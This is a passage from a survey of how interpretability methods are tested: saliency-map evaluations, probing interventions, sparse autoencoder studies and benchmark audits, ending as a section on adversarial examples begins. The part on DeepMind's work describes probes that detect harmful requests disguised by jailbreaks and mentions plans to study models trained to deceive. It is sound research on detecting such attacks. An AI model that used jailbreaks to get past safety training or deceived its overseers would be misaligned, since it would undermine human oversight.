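| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 60.30% | 80.87% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 59.76% | 75.69% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 9.23% | 15.69% |

Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal, and SmoothGrad did even worse on two of the collections. On Birdsnap, a network was still 65.02% accurate without the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest. VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging both did far better than random removal. VarGrad also makes many noisy copies of an image, but it scores each pixel by how much its gradient varies between them.

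In Hooker and colleagues' table, guided backpropagation narrowly beat random removal on all three collections when only 10% of the pixels were removed, although they wrote that the three basic methods did no better than random at any level of removal. Some of the poor results came from ranking pixels by signed scores, which puts strongly negative pixels last even though they may matter a great deal. Squaring the scores, which ranks pixels only by the size of their scores, made the basic methods slightly better than random. The maps of 2013 used absolute values, so they are closer to this squared version than to the signed version in the table.

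Remove-and-retrain measures whether the removed pixels were informative, which is not quite the same as whether the original network used them. If two regions of a photograph carry the same information, a map can correctly highlight the one the original network uses, and the new network will learn from the other. The new network might also learn from the shape of the blank area, since a bird-shaped hole still suggests a bird. Random removal leaves no such clue, which could be one reason it was so hard to beat.

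The test still ranks some methods differently from other tests. Guided backpropagation beat plain gradients in the blurring tests of Binder and colleagues, but with retraining it did worse on two of the three collections. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) repeated the test on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs. When pixels were selected for removal using guided backpropagation or integrated gradients, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone, whereas Grad-CAM did well. But the paper found that smoothing the maps from its own method improved their results, so the test may favour smooth maps.

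### Whether people can find faults with the maps

Even an accurate map is of little use for finding faults if people can't interpret it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on photographs in which every bird had a sky background and every dog had a bamboo forest. The network learned to rely on the backgrounds, and classified them with 97% accuracy even without an animal present. Maps from all 15 methods tested gave weight to the background.

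Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and one kind of map, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. For a sound model, the median ratings were 4 with gradients, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For a model that relied on backgrounds, they were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. Participants rejected models with other faults more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. The researchers cautioned that people who know dog breeds can judge the predictions directly, and might rely more on the maps in an unfamiliar task.

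The researchers in that study knew which fault to look for in the maps. In practice, an engineer may not know that a model is using a hospital's name printed on an X-ray as a shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore warned only some of their 200 participants about possible shortcuts. Besides saliency maps, they tested TCAV, which measures how strongly an output depends on a concept the user has chosen, and influence functions, which find the training examples that most affected a prediction. A control group saw only the predictions.

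| Shown to participants | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

SmoothGrad made people more doubtful of the flawed model, which they gave a median rating of 3, compared with 4 in the control group on the same scale. But 3 is the middle of the scale, not a rejection. Only the people who had both a warning and TCAV gave the model a median rating below the middle.

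False alarms were another problem. On X-rays of hands, guided backpropagation was the best of four saliency methods at highlighting a hospital tag that the network relied on. But it also highlighted the tag most strongly when the network did not rely on it, as expected of a method that partly redraws its input. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective* did not settle whether explanations can detect unknown shortcuts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different measure and concluded that some explanations may be able to.

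### What the scores cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some of these failures do not depend on the user. Their theorems cover methods with two properties that many researchers had considered strengths. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input $x$ and its average output over a baseline $\mu$, such as a black image or the training data:

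$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X)$$

It is linear if each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that divides credit among features using a formula from game theory.

Suppose a model has one input, with a baseline of 0 and a current value of 1, and a user wants to know whether raising the input further would raise the output. Two such models both output 1 at the baseline and 2 at the current value, so any complete method gives the input a score of 1 in both. But near the current value, one model's output is rising and the other's is falling. The user can't tell which is which from the score, because it depends on the difference in output between two distant points rather than on how the model behaves near the current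 value. The argument extends to models with many inputs if the method is also linear.

The general theorem concerns any rule for choosing between two possible behaviours near $x$ from the score alone. Specificity is the chance of accepting the first behaviour when it is the true one, and sensitivity is the chance of detecting the second when that is true. In the worst case over the possible models,

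$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin reaches the bound, so no rule can guarantee a better result. The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

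The theorem does not apply to linear models, which most attribution methods describe correctly, or to the plain gradient, which correctly shows whether a model responds to sufficiently small changes. It is also a worst-case result, so a method could still work well on the networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight data sets. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at identifying which features the output was sensitive to. Simpler methods such as the gradient could do better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing, although the task was to predict the effect of slightly changing a single pixel, which few users of saliency maps want to know. For questions like these, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature many times and recording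 the model's output.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related result for strongly correlated features. When two features are near-duplicates, two equally accurate models may rely on different ones. A ranking that must put one feature first then cannot stay the same across both models and be faithful to each.

### Removing a property that a probe has found

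To test whether a network uses a property that a probe can read, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, deleted the property from the network's activations. They trained a linear probe, took its direction $w$ (scaled to length 1) and removed that direction from every activation vector:

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

A new probe can often find the same property along another direction, so they repeated the removal until linear probes did no better than guessing. They then used the altered vectors for BERT's usual task, predicting a hidden word.

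Removing hundreds of directions would harm the predictions whatever the directions encoded, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In another control, they gave the model the correct labels back and retrained the layers that followed, to see whether the model needed the lost property itself.

Probe accuracy was a poor guide to how much removing information would hurt BERT's predictions. Probes could detect both parts of speech and where phrases began and ended, but removing part-of-speech information hurt the predictions badly, while removing phrase boundaries made almost no difference. A large effect is harder to interpret than a small one, because directions that predict part of speech may also carry other information about a word.

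Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, changed the training data instead of the activations. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using examples in which a property such as verb tense never varied. Knowing the tense could not help with this task, but probes still predicted it well above chance. Much of the information came from word vectors trained beforehand on other text. Networks trained on artificial data encoded even properties that were distributed at random.

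### Finding latents and intervening on them

Researchers usually find SAE latents by looking for ones whose activations vary with some behaviour. They then often use these latents for a different purpose, such as suppressing an answer by removing a latent or steering the model by strengthening one. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared how latents are found with how they are used, testing GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on eleven tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic.

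In one example, the researchers gave Gemma the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that the discovery method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the latent ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403, even though it changed the activations much less. The researchers chose this example after seeing their results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

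They measured the effect of an intervention with a gradient. If $\Delta$ is the change to the activations $H$ and $F$ is the model's output, then the average effect of a small change is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\, \nabla F(H)\big]$$

They compared this with the effect predicted by a linear probe fitted to the latent's activations. Suppose two activations are always equal but the model's output depends only on the second. A probe on the first predicts the output perfectly, yet changing the first alone does not affect the output. Latents in a language model are rarely exact copies of each other, but many are correlated.

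For latents chosen by the discovery method, the median effect according to the gradient was 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe's prediction, depending on the model. When Guo and colleagues steered the models very slightly, the results closely matched the gradient. When they removed single latents, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probe did so in 17% to 35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because it used only the last word of the prompt. Many of the latents were active only on earlier words, so the probe predicted no change for them, which counted as an error.

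These results do not mean that latents found from their activations are irrelevant to behaviour. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, selected latents in Gemma 2 2B that were active on nearly every example of a task, then removed them all at once. As a control, they removed equally many other latents that were active about as often and as strongly. The model had answered every test example correctly beforehand. These are the results for a TopK SAE:

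| Task | Latents removed | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word seen earlier | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Giving the label for a set of trigger words | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Applying rules about invented words | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translating a word | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

Across three SAE designs and four tasks, removing the selected groups of latents always reduced performance more than the control did, though the difference was under three percentage points for copying with a ReLU SAE. This is good evidence that the groups contribute to the model's performance.

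The effect of an individual latent was much less predictable. Hoang and colleagues removed one latent at a time in many contexts and recorded how the model's scores for all possible next words changed. Of 239 latents selected for the four tasks, only three changed the scores in a consistent direction. That makes sense for copying, where the right answer depends on the prompt, but the result was similar for latents tied to facts about which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 latents with enough data to analyse, only 25 had a consistent effect. Steering with one latent may therefore give different results in different prompts, even if the latent's description is accurate.

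A latent can also match a real feature in direction but never become active when the feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy network that represented 22 known features in eight dimensions. For each feature, a good SAE had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, ignoring the sign. Two of the 22 latents were never active when their feature appeared alone. In both cases the network had stored two features as opposite directions on one line, and the SAE had learned a single latent for the line. ReLU lets the latent respond to only one of the two. Keeping the sign of the similarity would have exposed both mismatches, so this is partly a measurement problem.

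The paper's abstract reports that up to 77% of latents were inactive in a deliberately poor SAE, but that figure includes many latents that did not match a feature well enough to count. In a later run, 3 of the 18 latents that did match well enough were inactive. Bal found 1 of 7 inactive in an SAE for GPT-2, but seven latents are too few to estimate a rate for language models.

### How long the tests took to arrive

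The first gradient maps appeared in December 2013. Remove-and-retrain followed four and a half years later, and the first of the two user studies appeared almost seven years after the maps. Both intervention studies of probes first circulated in 2020, about five years after probing began. The SAE comparisons by Hoang, Bal and Guo date from July to October 2026, about three years after the first widely noticed SAE papers.

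The length of the gap for SAEs depends on what counts as a test. Cunningham and colleagues intervened on latents in 2023, for one small grammatical task, so SAE research included this kind of test from the beginning. Researchers only later checked systematically whether the usual ways of finding latents predict what an intervention will do. The compute required plausibly explains some of the delay with saliency maps, since Hooker and colleagues trained 2,700 networks. It is a poor explanation for SAEs, because the gradient Guo and colleagues used takes a single backward pass per prompt.

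### The objection about unnatural states

Hooker and colleagues' objection to blanking out pixels applies to all tests that edit a working network. An edit may push the network into a state it never reaches by itself, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works. Retraining deals with this for images, but the network being tested is then a different one. Retraining helps less with activations, because a retrained language model might no longer use them in the same way.

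Guo and colleagues measured how much of each steering edit lay outside the directions in which activations varied across the observed prompts. The median share was close to 100%. However, they compared at most eleven prompts at a time, which can differ along at most ten directions in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so nearly any edit would fall mostly outside those directions. The result shows that those prompts could not have revealed the edit's effect, but it does not show that the model never enters such states.

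Controls are a better answer. If abnormal states alone had caused the damage in Hoang and colleagues' experiments, removing other latents of similar strength should have done about as much harm, but accuracy stayed above 90%. The random directions in amnesic probing serve the same purpose. Neither control is perfect, since some edits may take a network further from its normal states than others of the same size. Small edits reduce this risk. The gradient in Guo's experiments describes the effect of very small edits, and it stopped being accurate for most latents when the researchers steered at five times a latent's highest observed activation. Ravichander and her colleagues avoided the problem because they never edited an activation.

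The objection weakens the inference from "removing this latent ruins the answer" to "the model normally uses this latent to find the answer". It matters much less to someone who plans to steer a model, because the model will then run in the edited state.

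## Sparse autoencoders compared with simpler methods on practical tasks

Someone who only wants to classify text or steer a model needs a latent to work better or use fewer resources than the alternatives, whether or not it is one of the network's real features. Between January and March 2025, three groups published comparisons of SAEs with simpler methods on such tasks, and the SAEs did worse in nearly all of them. The three results are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind co-authored two of them and all three groups relied mainly on Gemma Scope SAEs.

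### 113 classification tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on probing in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. An ordinary linear probe can use any direction in activation space, so it may fit accidental patterns in the data when its training examples are few or faulty. If the autoencoder's latents correspond to real concepts, a probe restricted to a few of them should be less likely to fit such patterns.

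They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball and whether a tweet is happy. For each text, they took Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token. To build an SAE probe, they ranked the latents by how much their average activation differed between "yes" and "no" examples, kept the top 16 or 128, and trained a linear classifier on those. They compared the SAE probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including a linear classifier (logistic regression), decision trees and a small neural network. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example.

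Kantamneni and his colleagues chose between methods as a practitioner would, by picking whichever did best on validation data and using its test score. They did this once with only the baselines to choose from and once with SAE probes added, and the change in test AUC measures the SAEs' contribution. Trying many SAE probes and reporting the best test score would have overstated how well SAEs perform, because some probes would do well by luck.

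With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. An extra option can lower the test score because it sometimes scores best on validation data by chance. The researchers had expected little benefit here, so they also created four harder conditions.

| Condition | How they created it | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
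| Scarce data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | Between 5% and 95% of examples labelled "yes" | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Distribution shift | Eight tasks with altered test examples, some in another language | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions the validation data does not resemble the test data, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression. A latent can fail when the data shifts. One detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

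### Gains that disappeared against better baselines

Some early results had looked better for SAEs. In October 2024, Bricken and other researchers at Anthropic reported that SAE probes slightly beat ordinary ones on one dataset. They used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, not just its activation at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on a random selection of their tasks, the share that SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

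However, the baselines in that comparison still used only the last token. The researchers therefore built a baseline that could also use the whole text. If $x_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$, it computes

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \mathrm{softmax}_t(x_t \cdot q)$$

The baseline has two trained vectors, $q$, which sets each token's weight, and $v$, which scores the tokens. Adding this baseline to the comparison reduced the SAE win rate to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent wins had come from using more of the text.

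The same thing happened when they used SAEs to find faults in datasets. One latent that helped to separate human writing from ChatGPT's responded mainly to full stops. This exposed a flaw in the data, since the AI texts usually ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. But when they ran their logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation, so it could have led them to the same flaw.

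Another latent responded to ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known grammar dataset labels as correct. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of a sample of the dataset's labels. Logistic regression could also find mislabelled sentences. The latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences. But the two were about equally accurate across all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

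In a post about the work, Kantamneni and Engels wrote that they were repeatedly misled by promising SAE results that disappeared once they looked hard for a good baseline. They had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines, which makes their negative result more credible. They still found it easier to inspect a dataset with SAEs, because public tools already provide descriptions of the latents. They also thought their baseline check might miss a flaw that was only the second or third most important signal in the data.

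### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* in March 2025. They chose the task of recognising harmful requests to a chatbot because people outside interpretability cared about it and SAEs might have an advantage on it. Some of the requests were disguised by a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's safety training.

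The training data combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. The team added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and made harmless examples that looked dangerous, for instance by asking the model only to count the words in a harmful request. The 3,850 test examples came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and disguises that the probes had not been trained on.

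A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. The best single SAE latents did worse. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations helped, and probes with five or more latents nearly closed the gap, but a small one usually remained. SAE probes that were almost perfect on familiar data lost more accuracy on unfamiliar data than the linear probe did, although the team had predicted that SAE probes would transfer better.

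Part of the loss came from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction of the activations. The team trained linear probes on the reconstructions and compared them with probes trained on the original activations. The AUC was only 0.002 lower on familiar test data, but it was 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data, or 0.039 lower when the SAE was trained further on chat data. The reconstructions had therefore lost or distorted information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar data.

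SAEs did help the team find flaws in the training data. Before the final experiments, the team found that a latent that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating the two training sets. They realised that only the harmless set contained questions, and removed this and other accidental differences in format. The linear probe was also trained on the cleaned data, so the final comparison understates how useful the SAE had been. The team thought they might have found the flaws without SAEs, given more time.

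### The team's reasons for changing direction

Smith and his colleagues decided to give SAE research a lower priority, but wrote that their own experiment alone would not have led them to do so. Other groups had also reported failures in probing, steering and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). The few successes against proper baselines were mostly in narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. SAEs also had known defects, including absorption, missing features and latents that stay inactive on text they are supposed to detect. The team argued that if SAEs were a great step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which they outperform simpler methods.

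That argument depends on how widely people had searched and whether they had searched in the right places. The team found it unexpectedly hard to judge how much to conclude from any one success or failure, because they had started with a tool and then looked for a use for it. They did not call SAEs useless, and said they might return to them. They recommended spending much less effort on the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and more on understanding the defects. Their next projects were to compare versions of a model, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering.

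### Whether sparse probing tests the SAE

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that these probing experiments do not test what the team said they did. He argued that a probe on a few latents might generalise no better than an ordinary probe, even if the SAE split activations perfectly into human concepts.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose the SAE is perfect, so that an activation vector is exactly $x = \sum_i c_i f_i$, where each $f_i$ is the direction of a real feature and $c_i$ is its strength. An ordinary linear probe with weights $w$ then computes

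$$w \cdot x = \sum_i c_i\,(w \cdot f_i)$$

This is already a weighted sum of the true features. The SAE can remove some interference between features that share dimensions. Otherwise, it mainly restricts the probe to a few features. That helps only if a few features are enough to define the target, and "harmful intent" might depend on hundreds.

Marks concluded that the experiments tested the general idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. If that idea is wrong, it counts against interpretability as a whole more than against SAEs. The DeepMind team partly agreed, writing that they were now much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. One member replied to Marks that a close second place would have been acceptable, but that a large gap suggested the SAE had not found the right concepts.

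The size of the gap is weak evidence for that conclusion, since five latents nearly closed it. The experiment on reconstructions is better evidence. The probes in that experiment could use every direction, so Marks's objection to sparse probes does not apply to them, and they still did worse on unfamiliar data.

Marks proposed a different test, in which a person reads the descriptions of the latents and decides which ones a classifier may use. He and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They corrected it by removing latents related to gender, without needing any data in which gender and profession varied separately. Somebody later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepted that this made the result less impressive, but expected other problems to have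 no such shortcut. Another commenter doubted that such problems would arise often, because the effort spent on interpretability could go into collecting better data instead.

### Steering with latents, prompts and fine-tuning

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of making a language model bring a chosen concept into its answers. A language model judged each answer on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it was fluent, giving 0, 1 or 2 for each. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

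$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the whole score 0. Steering therefore scores 0 if it is too weak, or so strong that the answer becomes nonsense.

| Method | Average score (maximum 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting: asking the model to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoRA: training a small set of extra weights | 0.615 |
| Difference in means: adding the average difference between activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
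| SAE: strengthening one latent | 0.165 |

Prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions, but that doesn't matter to someone who just wants the model to mention a topic. The difference in means is a closer comparison because, like the SAE method, it adds a single direction to the activations, and it also beat the SAE. SAEs did worse than several baselines at detecting whether a text contained a concept, too.

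Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatic descriptions of the latents, which they acknowledged can be poor. Steering with a wrongly described latent will fail even if the latent has a strong and consistent effect.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) is a partial rebuttal that addresses this problem. Jørgensen and Hansen took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they looked for a tag that matched the posts on which the latent was often active. They discarded rare tags and latents with little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs from each site. They also chose the steering strength separately for each pair, while Wu and colleagues, by their account, had used one value for all latents.

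On several of the sites, SAE steering then scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though still below prompting. The gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed on the rating for including the concept. As a check, Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random latents using the old descriptions and got close to the original scores. The original result was therefore reproducible, but it depended on poor descriptions and a poor choice of latents.

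The LoRA and SAE scores are not directly comparable. Wu and colleagues measured LoRA on the original concepts, while the new SAE scores come from new concepts that Jørgensen and Hansen selected because a latent matched them well. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests they were easier. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may find no latent that matches it. The method also needs labelled data, which could instead be used for LoRA or the difference in means. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves described steering with latents as controlled damage to the model and saw its main value in research.

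Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, also found that the choice of latents matters. They trained 90 SAEs and compared each one's automated interpretability score with its steering score. The rank correlation was 0.298, so, ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time. They then selected latents by how much strengthening them changed the model's predictions for the next word, which requires no labels. This raised steering scores by an average of 52.5% over the best earlier selection method. With latents selected this way, the correlation between interpretability and steering scores disappeared.

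### Discovering unknown concepts

In probing and steering, the researcher names a concept in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argued that the failures of SAEs are confined to such tasks. Someone who already knows the concept can collect examples and train a probe, or write a prompt. SAEs should be more useful for discovering unknown concepts, because they produce a long list of candidates without a concept to search for.

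One of their two main examples is generating hypotheses. A researcher with thousands of news headlines and the number of clicks each received might want to know what attracts readers. An SAE turns each headline into a list of active latents, and the researcher can look for latents that predict clicks and read their descriptions. The other example is research that traces which concepts a language model represents while it adds two numbers or completes a poem.

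A hypothesis about headlines can be checked on new headlines, and it may be true even if the latent that suggested it is not a real feature of the language model. But if the question is what a model represents while it adds, a latent that is not a real feature gives a wrong answer. The null tests on random networks and the disagreement between seeds are therefore less of a problem for hypotheses about data. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) pairs SAE-generated hypotheses with statistical tests designed for large numbers of them. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses SAEs for discovery in images, with a case study in ecology.

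Peng and his colleagues distinguished between known and unknown concepts after seeing which tasks had gone well, and Movva had helped develop the method for generating hypotheses. The evidence also supports the distinction less clearly than they suggest. Finding unexpected flaws in a dataset is a kind of discovery, yet Kantamneni and colleagues matched their SAE results on those tasks with logistic regression. Marks also mentioned an exercise in discovering what was wrong with a model, in which searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs. A commenter on the DeepMind post thought SAEs could be useful for generating hypotheses, but said it was still unclear whether they did this better than methods that need no access to a model's activations and no compute-intensive training beforehand.

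Critics and supporters of SAEs nevertheless come closest to agreeing about using them for discovery. The DeepMind team also considered this use promising, though less ambitious than the original hope of a complete and precise list of a model's concepts. Marks had never relied on that hope, but accepted that people who had should lower their expectations.

### An audit of the benchmarks

Most SAE developers evaluated their designs with scores such as those in SAEBench rather than on tasks like these, assuming that a better score meant a better SAE. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six of SAEBench's metrics by repeating the same measurement, tracking scores during training, and comparing scores with the truth on artificial data.

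For the spurious correlation removal (SCR) metric, the experimenter trains a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are male, then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. For the targeted probe perturbation (TPP) metric, the experimenter trains one probe for each of several professions, then removes the latents that matter most to one probe. This should harm that probe much more than the others. Both scores depend on how many latents the experimenter removes.

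**Repeating the measurement.** Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs measured once each must differ by about

$$t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is reliable at the usual 95% level.

| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 tasks | 0.763 | 0.004 |
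| Probing with one latent, 5 tasks | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The first row uses the tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues collected, and the second is SAEBench's original version. For TPP with 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score.

Chanin trained four SAEs of clearly different designs and measured them at 28 points during training. With 500 latents removed, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, so a barely trained SAE would have scored higher than a finished one. SCR fell for two of the four SAEs even at its standard setting of 10 latents.

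A score may fall during training because the metric is faulty or because the SAE has become worse in some respects. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, had found that SAEs trained on less data often showed less absorption. Telling which explanation is correct requires SAEs whose true quality is known.

To compare the scores with the truth, Chanin used *SynthSAEBench*, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built with 16,384 known features, many arranged in hierarchies. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on it and added an artificial perfect SAE. The table shows the rank correlation between each metric and how closely the latents' directions matched the true feature directions. The three settings are 1, 4 and 16 latents for probing, and 10, 100 and 500 for the other two metrics.

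| Metric | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for a single feature | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| TPP | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

At its highest setting, SCR tended to give better SAEs lower scores. Even at its standard setting, it ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP scores were unrelated to SAE quality at the standard setting of 10. At the highest setting their correlation with quality was 0.60, but this is weak evidence that TPP measures quality, because the correlation was 0.71 on control tasks about features the SAEs lacked the capacity to learn. These results make it much more likely that flaws in the metrics caused the falling scores on Gemma, and Chanin advised against using either metric.

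### What this implies for small improvements in design

SAE designers usually compare versions that differ only slightly. To imitate this, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed in the number of nested dictionaries, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measurements reliably distinguished the variants. Four measured reconstruction, two used the 113 probing tasks, and one was part of RAVEL, a causal editing test.

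On nine other measurements, each of the three seeds produced a different winner. If the winner were chosen at random from four variants, this would happen three times in eight. A designer who trained each variant once and ran one of these tests would have picked a winner mostly by luck. The metrics also disagreed with each other. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs, but only 0.08 for the similar ones.

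Researchers had been choosing between designs in this way since 2023, and each new design built on earlier winners. The improvements in reconstruction were probably real, because reconstruction error was the steadiest of the measures, but it is much less clear that they made SAEs better at anything else. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 on their probing tasks and found a slight upward trend in performance that was not statistically significant. Kantamneni and Engels took this as a sign that reconstruction is a poor proxy for usefulness.

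Chanin's results could also mean that some designs did improve, but by too little for the tests to detect. The probing tasks are the most reliable part of the benchmark and should have revealed a large improvement, but even with them it is hard to tell close variants apart. Flat scores are therefore ambiguous evidence of saturation, since new designs may have stopped adding anything or may have added something nobody could measure.

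Progress may be easier to detect when a design targets a specific defect. Smith and his colleagues cited the Matryoshka design as a recent reason for optimism, because a fairly small change to the training loss seemed to have reduced absorption substantially. Chanin did not audit the absorption score, which measures that defect rather than general quality.

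## Defences against adversarial examples tested by adaptive attack

SAE designers have been competing on proxy metrics that barely distinguish variants. Researchers who protect image classifiers from adversarial examples have a much clearer measure, because a defence fails if someone can find slightly altered images that still fool the network. Even so, between 2015 and 2020 they repeatedly published defences that looked strong and then failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

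### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it, although it should look the same to a person. If $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct class and $f$ the class the network chooses, then an altered image $x'$ is adversarial when

$$f(x') \ne y \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert x' - x\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ is meant to keep the altered image looking the same as the original. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three common ways to measure the change: the number of altered pixels, the Euclidean distance, and the largest change to any single value. The most common test uses the last of these, with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes. The attacker may then change all 3,072 colour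 values in a photograph, each by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

Such small changes matter because they add up. If the network's score were a weighted sum of the 3,072 values, changing every value by 8/255 in the harmful direction would shift the score about as much as moving 96 typical values across their full range. For a deep network, attackers usually calculate the gradient of the error with respect to the image, much as saliency methods do. They then repeatedly take small steps in the direction that increases the error, keeping the total change within the limit.

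Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every permitted change. Researchers can't test every change, so they run strong attacks and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that this gives only an upper bound, because someone may later find a better attack.

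### Defensive distillation

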